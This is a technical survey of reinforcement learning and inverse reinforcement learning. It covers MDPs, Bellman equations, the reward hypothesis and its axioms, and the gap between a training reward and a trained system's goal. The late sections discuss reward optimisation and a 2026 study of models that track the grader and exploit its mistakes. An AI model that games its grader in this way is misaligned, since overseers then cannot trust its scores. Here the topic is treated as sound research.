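# Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning as models of agency in artificial systems

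## Agents, environments and rewards: the basic model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. The reward is only a number the system receives after each action. Developers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and to train large language models. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer, from observed behaviour, a reward that would explain it. The two fields give fairly exact meanings to loose words such as *agent* and *goal*, so researchers use them when they ask whether an artificial system is an agent and what its goals are.

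Reinforcement learning has roots in psychology and applied mathematics. Around the turn of the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike taught cats to open boxes using only rewards and punishments, and in the 1950s Richard Bellman worked out how to plan a series of decisions whose effects are uncertain. The two lines of work came together late in the century. The best-known connection, which Haas describes in *Reinforcement Learning: A Brief Guide for Philosophers of Mind*, is the mid-1990s finding that a learning rule from computer science closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons in the mammalian brain.

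### The loop and the Markov decision process

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), distinguishes between the agent, which learns and chooses actions, and the environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new observation, then chooses again. The steps need not be equal lengths of time, and the actions can be anything from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding to go to graduate school. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot collects empty cans. Its state is its battery level, either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge.

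A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes such a loop mathematically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a tuple of five parts, (S, A, p, r, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each such step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

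In a simple example, a mouse is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in one of the three middle cells and moves one cell left or right at each step. An episode, meaning one run through the task, ends when the mouse reaches either end cell. Reaching cell 4, which holds cheese, gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The moves never fail, so all the transition probabilities are 1 or 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

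"Markov" means that the current state and action must contain everything relevant to what happens next. Sutton and Barto regard this more as a restriction on how the state is described than on the world itself. For the mouse, the cell number is enough. If the cheese appeared only after a visit to cell 1, the state would also have to record whether the mouse had been there.

Often the agent cannot see the state. A robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* that a picture of a door may fit many places that call for different actions. Such cases are modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the environment still has a Markov state but the agent receives only an observation that depends on that state, perhaps with noise. The agent must then base its choices on its whole history of observations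 or on a summary of it, such as a belief state, which gives a probability for each state the environment might be in. Suppose the corridor is dark and the mouse gives cells 1, 2 and 3 equal odds. It steps right and the episode continues. It cannot have started in cell 3, so it is now in cell 2 or cell 3, with a probability of one half each. If a second step right does not end the episode either, it must now be in cell 3. The belief state has the Markov property even when a single observation does not, so much of the theory carries over, but the agent must handle infinitely many possible beliefs even with only three cells.

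### Policies, returns and values

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It gives a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin in every cell. Different policies earn different returns, the return being the sum of the rewards still to come, where every step of delay multiplies a reward by another factor of γ:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

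A mouse that walks straight from cell 1 to the cheese collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. A mouse that starts in cell 2 but goes back to cell 1 first takes four steps to reach the cheese, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729.

Murphy gives two reasons for using a discount factor. It keeps the return finite when the interaction could go on forever, and it favours getting things done early. The discount factor can also be read as a risk of interruption. With γ at 0.9, it is as if the mouse had a one in ten chance of being removed from the corridor after each step, which would make its probability of getting from cell 1 to the cheese 0.81. At γ = 0, only the next reward would count, and the mouse would have no reason to prefer either direction in cells 1 and 2. At γ = 1, delay would not reduce the return, so a mouse that paced between cells 2 and 3 for an hour before eating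 would do as well as one that went straight to the cheese. Sutton and Barto include a similar problem as an exercise, in which a maze robot earns +1 for escaping, with no discount, and never gets better at it. Their more usual reward for mazes is −1 for every step before the escape.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on. This depends on how the agent then acts, so each policy π has its own value function Vπ(s). For a mouse that tosses a coin in every cell to choose its direction, the values of cells 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67. For a mouse that always goes left, all three are 0. The optimal value, V(s), is the highest that any policy achieves, and in a finite MDP at least one policy achieves it in every state at once. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

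Reward and value are easily confused. Haas illustrates the difference with a cup of coffee. Drinking it is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. Similarly, cell 3 has the highest value in the corridor even though arriving there gives no reward.

### The Bellman equation

Values in neighbouring states constrain one another. A state is worth the reward from the best next step plus the discounted worth of the place where that step leads. In symbols this is the Bellman equation, here for optimal values, with the sum running over the possible next states s′:

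V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) ( r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) )

The same relation holds between action values:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) ( r(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) )

Replacing the maximum with an average over the actions that a fixed policy takes gives the equation for that policy's value. There is one equation for each state, and in a finite MDP with γ below 1, the equations together have exactly one solution.

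The corridor's three equations are simple enough to solve by hand. The end cells have value 0 because no reward follows after the episode ends. From cell 3, a step right gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while a step left gives nothing now and at most a discounted 1 later, so V(3) = 1. From cell 2, a step right gives no reward but leads to cell 3, for a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Going left first can only delay the cheese, so V(2) = 0.9. From cell 1, a step left ends the episode with nothing, while a step right gives 0.9 × 0.9, so V(1) = 0.81. The action values follow from these state values. A step left from cell 2 leads to cell 1, so Q(2, left) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is the return of the wandering mouse above, while Q(2, right) = 0.9.

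| Cell | V | Q, left | Q, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

With this table, the mouse can choose well without looking ahead, by comparing two numbers and taking the action with the larger one. The table also shows how much value a wrong step loses: 0.81 in cell 1, where the step is final, but only 0.171 in cell 2, where the mouse can still turn back.

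### Learning the values and computing them

Whoever filled in that table already knew the corridor. A mouse that does not know where the cheese is, or even what its own moves do, has to find the numbers by trying. Methods that do this without building any picture of the environment go by the name model-free, and Q-learning is the classic one. The learner keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a newer one:

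Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves an estimate. Suppose α is 0.5, all the estimates start at 0, and the mouse starts in cell 2 and happens to go right twice. The first step changes no estimates, because it gives a reward of 0 and leads to a cell whose estimates are still 0. The second step reaches the cheese, and Q(3, right) rises from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. On the next run, the first step still gives a reward of 0, but the best estimate in cell 3 is now 0.5, so Q(2, right) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. With repeated runs, Q(2, right) climbs towards 0.9.

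The quantity inside the large brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between two successive predictions of the same thing. This kind of error matches the dopamine recordings. Haas gives an example from weather forecasting. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, a temporal-difference learner lowers its Monday estimate on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday. Monte Carlo methods run each episode to its end before updating, then average the actual returns.

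Q-learning reaches the right values only if the learner keeps trying both actions in every cell, including the ones that look worse. This is usually called exploration, and it means giving up some reward. A mouse that instead always took the action with the highest estimate, and went left whenever there was a tie, would walk to cell 0 on its first run, earn nothing, leave every estimate at 0 and repeat the same run forever.

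Model-based methods choose actions by predicting their results. If the mouse knows the transition probabilities and the reward function, it can compute the values without taking a step. Value iteration, for example, sets every value to 0 and then repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all the cells at once. The first sweep gives cell 3 its value of 1. The second uses that 1 to give cell 2 its value of 0.9, the third gives cell 1 its value of 0.81, and a fourth changes nothing.

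In the original corridor, the two mice end up behaving the same way, so an observer could not tell them apart. They behave differently if the cheese is moved to cell 0 and both mice know it. The planner recomputes its values, gets the mirror image of the old ones and turns left at once. The model-free mouse has only its stored values, and Q(2, right) is still 0.9, so from cell 2 it walks right to cell 4, which is now empty. That trip lowers Q(3, right) from 1 to 0.5 but leaves Q(2, right) unchanged, so the mouse goes right again on the next run. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between habitual and goal-directed behaviour, although how well the two distinctions match is disputed.

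Neither method can compute exact values in large problems. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Practical systems approximate the values instead, typically with a neural network in place of the table. They tend to be most accurate in the states they encounter most often. Sutton and Barto suspect that TD-Gammon, a program that plays backgammon with exceptional skill, may choose badly in a large fraction of all possible positions. Some methods adjust the policy directly without estimating values, so an optimal policy does not prove that the system following it contains anything like V or Q.

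### What lies outside the agent

An MDP assumes a boundary between agent and environment, which the modeller has to draw first. Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of its environment, as are an animal's muscles and skeleton. The boundary depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still find the task hard, as people do with a Rubik's cube. Sutton and Barto also let the boundary vary with the purpose of the model. In a model of driving, the actions could be muscle twitches, turns of the steering wheel or choices of where to go. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go much further and argue that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on choices of this kind.

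The reward signal also falls outside the agent. In a living animal, and in many robots, the machinery that produces it is presumably inside the body, but Sutton and Barto place it in the environment because reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left. This suits engineers, who write the reward function to communicate what the system should achieve, but it fits animals less well. The corridor contains only cheese, and something in the mouse has to turn its taste into a reward. Haas reports that how this happens is still debated, and that the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield call the puzzle the paradox of reward. Murphy instead draws an agent that computes its reward internally by comparing its state with a goal it holds. The two diagrams give the same equations but differ on whether the goal counts as part of the agent or part of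 its circumstances.

Reinforcement learning textbooks describe the agent's goal as maximizing reward. Sutton and Barto hypothesize that everything people mean by goals and purposes fits this form, though not everyone accepts this. Even where it does fit, the reward that engineers used in training is distinct from what the trained system's behaviour is directed at, and the word *goal* is best kept for the latter.

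### The inverse problem

In 1998 Stuart Russell proposed reasoning from behaviour back to reward, using measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment to determine the reward function it is optimizing. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addressed this problem for Markov decision processes, both when the observer knows the whole policy and when the observer has seen only a finite number of runs. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills by letting them watch experts, and to find out what rewards natural systems optimize. In the corridor example, the observer sees the mouse go right from cells 1, 2 and 3 and looks for a reward function that makes this the best policy. A reward of 1 for arriving at the cheese is one answer, but many other reward functions also fit,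 and Ng and Russell already treated this as the key issue.

Working out whether an artificial system has goals requires both the forward model and the inverse problem. Its developers can usually look up the reward they trained it on, and the forward model then predicts how a system that maximizes that reward would behave. Whether the finished system does maximize that reward has to be inferred from its behaviour, which is the inverse problem. Solving the inverse problem also requires the forward model, because a proposed goal has to predict behaviour. A record that the mouse went right in cells 1, 2 and 3 gives no grounds for expecting it to act differently when the cheese moves to cell 0. An observer who has concluded that the mouse is after cheese expects it to turn left. The planning mouse would do so on the first run after the move, but the mouse with the stored values would not.

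## Can every goal be written as a reward?

Looking for the reward behind a system's behaviour makes sense only if a reward can describe what the behaviour is directed at. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that it can. This assumption is called the reward hypothesis, and Richard Sutton put it forward in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...". A scalar is a single number, and the cumulative sum of rewards is called the return.

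People often confuse Sutton's hypothesis with a claim about intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximizing reward is enough to produce behaviour that shows most if not all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence, without separate goals for perception, language or social skill. This does not follow from Sutton's hypothesis. The mouse in the corridor maximizes its reward by comparing two numbers in each of three cells, which is too simple to count as intelligence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to link the two ideas. If intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy defined it, and every goal is a matter of maximizing reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. *Reward is not enough*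 (Glukhov, 2022) denies that reward maximization can explain knowledge, language, imitation and several other activities on Silver's list. Even if Glukhov is right, rewards might still be able to express every goal.

The claim that agents maximize reward is separate from the claim that every goal can be written as a reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes Sutton and Barto as writing that a reinforcement learning agent is always trying to increase its reward. But the mouse with stored values, which had learned from reward, kept walking to an empty cell after the cheese had moved. A theorem about what rewards can express can't settle whether trained systems seek reward.

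### The axioms behind the hypothesis

As Murphy points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals" and "purposes" mean. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between outcomes. An outcome is either a history, which is a finite sequence of observations and actions, or a lottery that yields different histories with different probabilities. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the histories it produces always rank higher under the goal.

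Write A ≽ B when A is at least as good as B, A ~ B when the two are equally good, and pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. Four conditions on such preferences come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. An agent may be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but it may not lack a view.
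- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers apples to bananas must also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some weighting of the coin makes a gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as the thing in between.

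Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes and assigns each lottery the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists, and independence justifies averaging the utilities. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

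Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others found in experiments that people often violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it, so a person can pursue a coherent goal badly. That is reasonable, but it makes the goal harder to infer for an observer who sees only the behaviour.

The four axioms already yield a reward of a kind. Let the reward for each step be the utility of the history after that step minus its utility before. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. The trouble is that such a reward may depend on everything that happened earlier. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, as the reward in the corridor does, and to obtain one Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and t·A the outcome in which t comes first and A follows. For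 every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

For example, let γ(t) be 0.9, let A be cheese on the next step, and let B be nothing. The lottery on the left then gives the mouse a 52.6% chance of cheese after one extra step, and the one on the right gives it a 47.4% chance of cheese without the delay. The mouse must be indifferent between them, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it is, since 0.526 × 0.9 ≈ 0.474.

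The discounted sum follows in a few lines. In terms of utilities, and after multiplying through by 1 + γ(t), the axiom becomes

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. Then t·B is just the step t, and

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A)

If we call u(t) the reward for the step, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this rule repeatedly to the rest gives the return. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that any preference based on such a sum obeys the five axioms. Their discount can vary from step to step, which is more general than the usual return. Preferences yield a fixed discount factor only if the same γ works for every step.

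### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from tasks instead of axioms. A designer, Alice, wants a learner, Bob, to do something, and she looks for a Markov reward that conveys it. She might specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. With a ranking of trajectories, she can specify, for instance, that Bob should reach the goal safely within thirty steps or else a subgoal within twenty. Abel and colleagues found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

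One of their examples is the instruction to always move in the same direction. In the corridor, this makes "always left" and "always right" acceptable and rules out the other six deterministic policies, which go left in some cells and right in others. Suppose some Markov reward made both acceptable policies optimal from each of the three middle cells. Let s be any of these cells. Since "always right" is optimal, a mouse that steps right from s and keeps going right earns the optimal value V(s), so Q(s, right) = V(s). Likewise, since "always left" is optimal, Q(s, left) = V(s).

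So both actions are optimal in every cell. The optimal values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation of every policy, including those that mix actions. Each policy's Bellman equation has only one solution, so every policy has the optimal values. All eight policies are therefore optimal, including one that goes right in cell 1 and left in cell 2 and so paces between them forever. Any Markov reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal also makes this pacing optimal.

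Alice might relax her requirement and let the two acceptable policies earn different amounts, as long as both earn more than the other six. This also fails. Suppose "always right" earns more than "always left". Then "always left" is not optimal, and by the policy improvement theorem, changing its action in a single cell can produce a better policy. That policy goes right in one cell and left in two, so it is unacceptable, yet it earns more than "always left", which is acceptable.

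The proof relies on the mouse being able to start in any of the three cells. If it always started in cell 2, a reward of 1 at each end of the corridor would be enough. Walking straight out in either direction would earn 0.9, and pacing would earn nothing.

Inexpressible tasks also turn up when tasks are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their test for a matching reward is fast because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often and how soon the policy takes each action in each state. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards,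 and linear programming, a standard method, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

Bowling and colleagues trace failures of this type to their fifth axiom, under which an earlier step can shrink a preference between two continuations but never reverse it. The goal "pick a direction and stick to it" violates this axiom because a step right is better than a step left if the previous step was to the right, and worse if it was to the left. This explains why the reward cannot exist, but the instruction is still a goal, and people often give each other instructions like it.

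### Several aims, caution and keeping options open

It is easy to make any single deterministic policy optimal by giving a reward of 0 for every action it takes and −1 for every other action. But in a complex environment, training rarely finds the best policy, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones. They examine three families of goals and conclude that Markov rewards can express almost none of these goals.

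The first family has several objectives, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward can reproduce the ranking, a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. Many sensible rankings do not fit this form. Suppose cell 0 contains water, also worth 1, and the mouse starts in cell 2. The goal is to make the smaller of its expected food and water rewards as large as possible. "Always right" earns 0.9 in food and nothing in water, and "always left" earns the reverse, so both score 0. A mouse that tosses a coin in cell 2 and then walks straight on expects 0.45 of each, so it scores 0.45, the best of the three. A weighted sum with equal weights gives all three policies the same total, and with unequal weights, one of the straight walks beats the coin toss. The goal therefore violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as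 good as either.

Constraints can also violate the axioms. Suppose an animal should gather as much food as it can while keeping its chance of dying below 10%. A poor feeding ground with a 5% risk is then better than a rich one with a 15% risk, which exceeds the limit. But if the animal instead flips a coin to decide between going out and staying safely at home, the risks fall to 2.5% and 7.5%. Both are within the limit, so the rich ground is now better because it has more food. Independence forbids this reversal. A strict order of priority, such as safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker, violates continuity instead, because no chance of a faster trip makes up for even a small loss of safety. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) shows that several rewards together can characterize any set of deterministic policies, including the one Alice could not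 capture with a single reward. A designer who uses several rewards gives up the guarantee that the goal obeys the axioms.

Risk aversion poses a different kind of problem. Most people would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble pays more on average. Economists model this with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as its square root. A person with nothing then prefers the sure 5, because √5 is about 2.24 while the gamble is worth half of √11, about 1.66. For someone who already has 100, the gamble is slightly better, at 10.27 against 10.25. The right choice therefore depends on past winnings, which a Markov reward for the present choice cannot reflect. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, their returns differ only in zero point and unit.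 No Markov reward can therefore reproduce the square root or the other standard risk-averse utilities across all conceivable trajectories. A suitable reward may still exist in a particular environment, where many trajectories are impossible, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of that environment, and it may fail elsewhere.

The third family consists of modal goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In the corridor, a mouse that starts in cell 2 loses that ability only by entering cell 0 or cell 4, so a penalty for entering either end expresses the goal. If a one-way door lets the mouse go from cell 2 to cell 1 but not back, the penalty must cover cell 1 as well. Skalse and Abate prove that in each environment some ordinary reward fits a given modal goal, but that no single reward fits it in all environments,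 apart from trivial cases. This matters for a robot that learns in a simulator and then works in the real world. Modal goals also fall outside Bowling and colleagues' framework, because the same history can be good in one environment and bad in another.

### Adding memory to the state

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that these examples leave too much out of the state. If the mouse remembers the direction of its first step, even from one run to the next, a reward of −1 for every step the other way expresses "pick a direction and stick to it" perfectly. The state is now the cell plus the remembered direction (left, right or none yet), so three states become at most nine. For the square-root gambler, it is enough to add a running total to the state. Bowling and colleagues show more generally that if the first four axioms hold, a reward that depends on the whole history always exists.

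A whole history is much harder to store and learn from than a remembered direction. With two actions, there are more than a million possible action sequences of twenty steps. No history occurs twice in the same run, so a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each one gets hardly any chance to correct it. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory, or a limited outside observer, may be unable to compute the reward at all. The designer can avoid this by storing only what the goal requires, but must work out what that is before training starts. Abel and colleagues also object that economists, biologists and psychologists use reward to mean the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of a solar panel, and that a number no longer has this meaning if it depends on the entire past.

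Memory helps with goals that break only the fifth axiom, but it does not repair every failure. A limit on the chance of dying still violates independence when the state includes the full history, and values that an agent cannot compare remain incomparable however much it remembers. Memory does not help with modal goals either, because the mouse's history contains no record of a one-way door it never tried. Some kinds of caution also cannot be fully expressed as a reward, even with memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 for itself, and is heavily penalized for variance in its total. Its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, and remembering the first number makes that policy expressible. But no reward can express the complete ranking of policies by variance, because variance is not an average of utilities over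 histories.

### Scalar reward and learning without an end

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan count the reward hypothesis among three "dogmas" of the field, although they say it hardly deserves the name and do not want to abandon it. They want researchers to recognize that any goal written as a Markov reward must satisfy all five axioms. They worry most about completeness. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may be incomparable, and perhaps even a walk on the beach and breakfast, yet a reward function has to put each pair on one scale. They recommend that researchers continue to consider other ways of expressing goals, including constraints, logical formulas and open-ended goals.

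Another of their dogmas is treating learning as the search for a solution, after which learning can stop. (The remaining one is a focus on environments that leaves the agent without a standard model.) This view is natural for Markov decision processes, where there is always an optimal policy to find. Once the mouse's action values are right, it has nothing left to learn. But if someone keeps moving the cheese without warning, no fixed set of values stays right, and a good learner keeps adjusting. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call this learning as adaptation and want the field to drop the older view. They leave open how to define it precisely and how to evaluate a learner when there is no optimum to compare it with.

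Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, try to fill that gap with ideas from evolutionary biology. In their account, adaptation combines improvement towards an objective with a search for novelty that has no objective, in which organisms move into new niches, change their surroundings and need only be good enough to survive. To apply this account within a single organism's lifetime, they draw on unconfirmed theories that something like natural selection acts on patterns of brain activity.

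Hamidi and Deacon accept the five-axiom theorem but argue that living things break two of the axioms, completeness and independence. They say that completeness fails for an organism's ultimate goal of persisting and reproducing, because evolution produces ways of life that no common scale can rank, such as those of grass and grasshoppers. This is the weaker of their two arguments, because completeness is a condition on a single agent's preferences, and the lack of a ranking between two species does not show that either species has incomplete preferences. Against independence, they argue that bodily needs such as temperature and acidity act as limits to stay within, more than as quantities to maximize, and that a goal like gathering food within a "survival budget" of risk is the kind of constraint that reverses preferences. A lethal limit alone does not break independence, since a large negative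 reward for dying satisfies all five axioms. The argument works only if the animal treats a certain probability of death as a ceiling instead of weighing the danger against the food.

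## The reward used in training and the goal the trained system pursues

Even if a reward expresses the designer's goal exactly, a system trained on it may pursue something else. The reward is a number that the designer's program computes during training. Training produces a policy, which most modern systems store in the parameters of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. The system's goal, if it has one, is whatever best explains the policy's behaviour, including in situations that never came up in training. In the corridor, the reward is 1 for reaching cell 4, and the policy may be to go right in every cell. The mouse's goal could be to get the cheese or to reach the right-hand end, but a mouse that merely repeats a habit might have no goal.

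### One policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, lets the policy act, adds up the return G that followed each action, and changes each parameter θ by the rule

θ ← θ + α G · ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ

where α is the learning rate. The derivative measures how much the log of the action's probability rises when θ rises, so the rule pushes hardest towards actions that a large return followed.

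Suppose the mouse has one parameter for each of the three middle cells and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Each parameter starts at 0, so the mouse is equally likely to go left or right. For a step right, the derivative equals the probability of going left, which is initially 0.5. Suppose α is 1 and the mouse starts in cell 2, goes right twice and eats the cheese. The return from the first step is 0.9, so the parameter for cell 2 rises from 0 to 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the probability of going right there rises from 50% to 61%. If the cheese had been worth 2, the parameter would have risen to 0.9 and the probability to 71%. If the mouse had gone left twice and found cell 0 empty, the return would have been 0 and the parameters would not have changed.

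The program multiplies by the reward in this calculation, then discards it and keeps only the 0.45. Nobody can recover the reward from that number, because cheese worth 2 and a learning rate of 0.5 would have produced the same result. The trained mouse needs no reward signal to keep walking right, and none of its three parameters represents reward. A large network may well contain a representation of reward, but the update does not require one. Many practical methods, including the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), also train a second network, called the critic, to predict returns, and scale each update by how much the result exceeded the prediction. After training, the policy network, or actor, can run without the critic.

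In 2026 slides on what reward corresponds to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes opposing demands that reward be simple enough to supply update signals and that it be what the agent tries to achieve. The REINFORCE algorithm requires only the update signal.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, someone who would rather have the reward for eating pizza than the pizza itself would be a reward optimizer. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

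Turner starts from the update rule, under which reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. He adds that training mostly strengthens computations that are already running. In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Early on, the AI's computations deal with recognizing rubbish and picking it up. It has no thoughts about the button yet, so reward can't strengthen any. By the time it understands what the button does, it already aims to tidy up. Turner then argues that a system with this aim, if it understands its own training, can predict that pressing the button itself would turn it into a button-presser that leaves rubbish on the floor. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

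Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a target that is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly care about other things. Turner also does not accept that the convergence theorems of reinforcement learning show that trained systems will seek reward, because the theorems assume that the learner tries every action, and a real system that did so would soon destroy itself.

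The premise about the update rule is hard to dispute, but the one about timing is weak for language models. Pretraining includes text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning, so a model can reason about what will score well early in its own reinforcement learning, which then strengthens that reasoning when it leads to higher reward. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. The premise about foresight applies only to a system that already has a stable goal and can predict how training would change it.

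Other critics think Turner has the general case backwards. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Planners, such as the mouse that turned left once it knew the cheese had moved, are the clearest example. A system that scores every plan by predicted reward and carries out the best one pursues predicted reward by construction. Turner's 2023 note leaves room for this, but an exception for planning algorithms doesn't fully solve the problem, because model-free training could also produce a network that has learned to plan internally. Knowing which algorithm trained a system is therefore not enough to determine what the system optimizes.

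Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a different reply, based on training pressure, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They argue that tracking the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, earns high reward under almost any reward function. The redness in Turner's example may accompany reward in one task, but over thousands of different tasks almost nothing except the grader's approval accompanies it every time. However, following the task's instructions also accompanies reward nearly everywhere if the grader is accurate. Tracking the grader has an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes, so the strength of the pressure depends on how common those mistakes are and how easily the system can find them.

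### Getting the cheese or going right

A mouse trained only with the cheese at cell 4 may have learned to get the cheese or to go right. Both behaviors earn the same return from every cell, and we can distinguish them only by moving the cheese.

A slightly richer policy shows how the same reward can lead to either. Suppose the mouse goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(uc + v))), where c is the smell of the cheese, positive when it comes from the right and negative when it comes from the left, and u and v are the parameters. The parameter v pushes the mouse right whatever it smells. Every policy-gradient update changes u by c times as much as it changes v, so if both start at 0 and the smell in training is always c, then u = cv throughout. If the cheese is then moved to cell 0, the smell becomes −c, and uc + v becomes −c²v + v, or v(1 − c²).

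Training has made v positive, so the mouse's direction depends on the strength of the smell. With a faint smell of 0.5, the term is 0.75v, and the mouse tends to walk right, away from the cheese. With a strong smell of 2, the term is −3v, and the mouse tends to turn left, towards the cheese. With a smell of exactly 1, it is equally likely to go either way. The reward was the same in all three cases, but the strength with which each feature registered differed, and this determined which feature the policy came to rely on.

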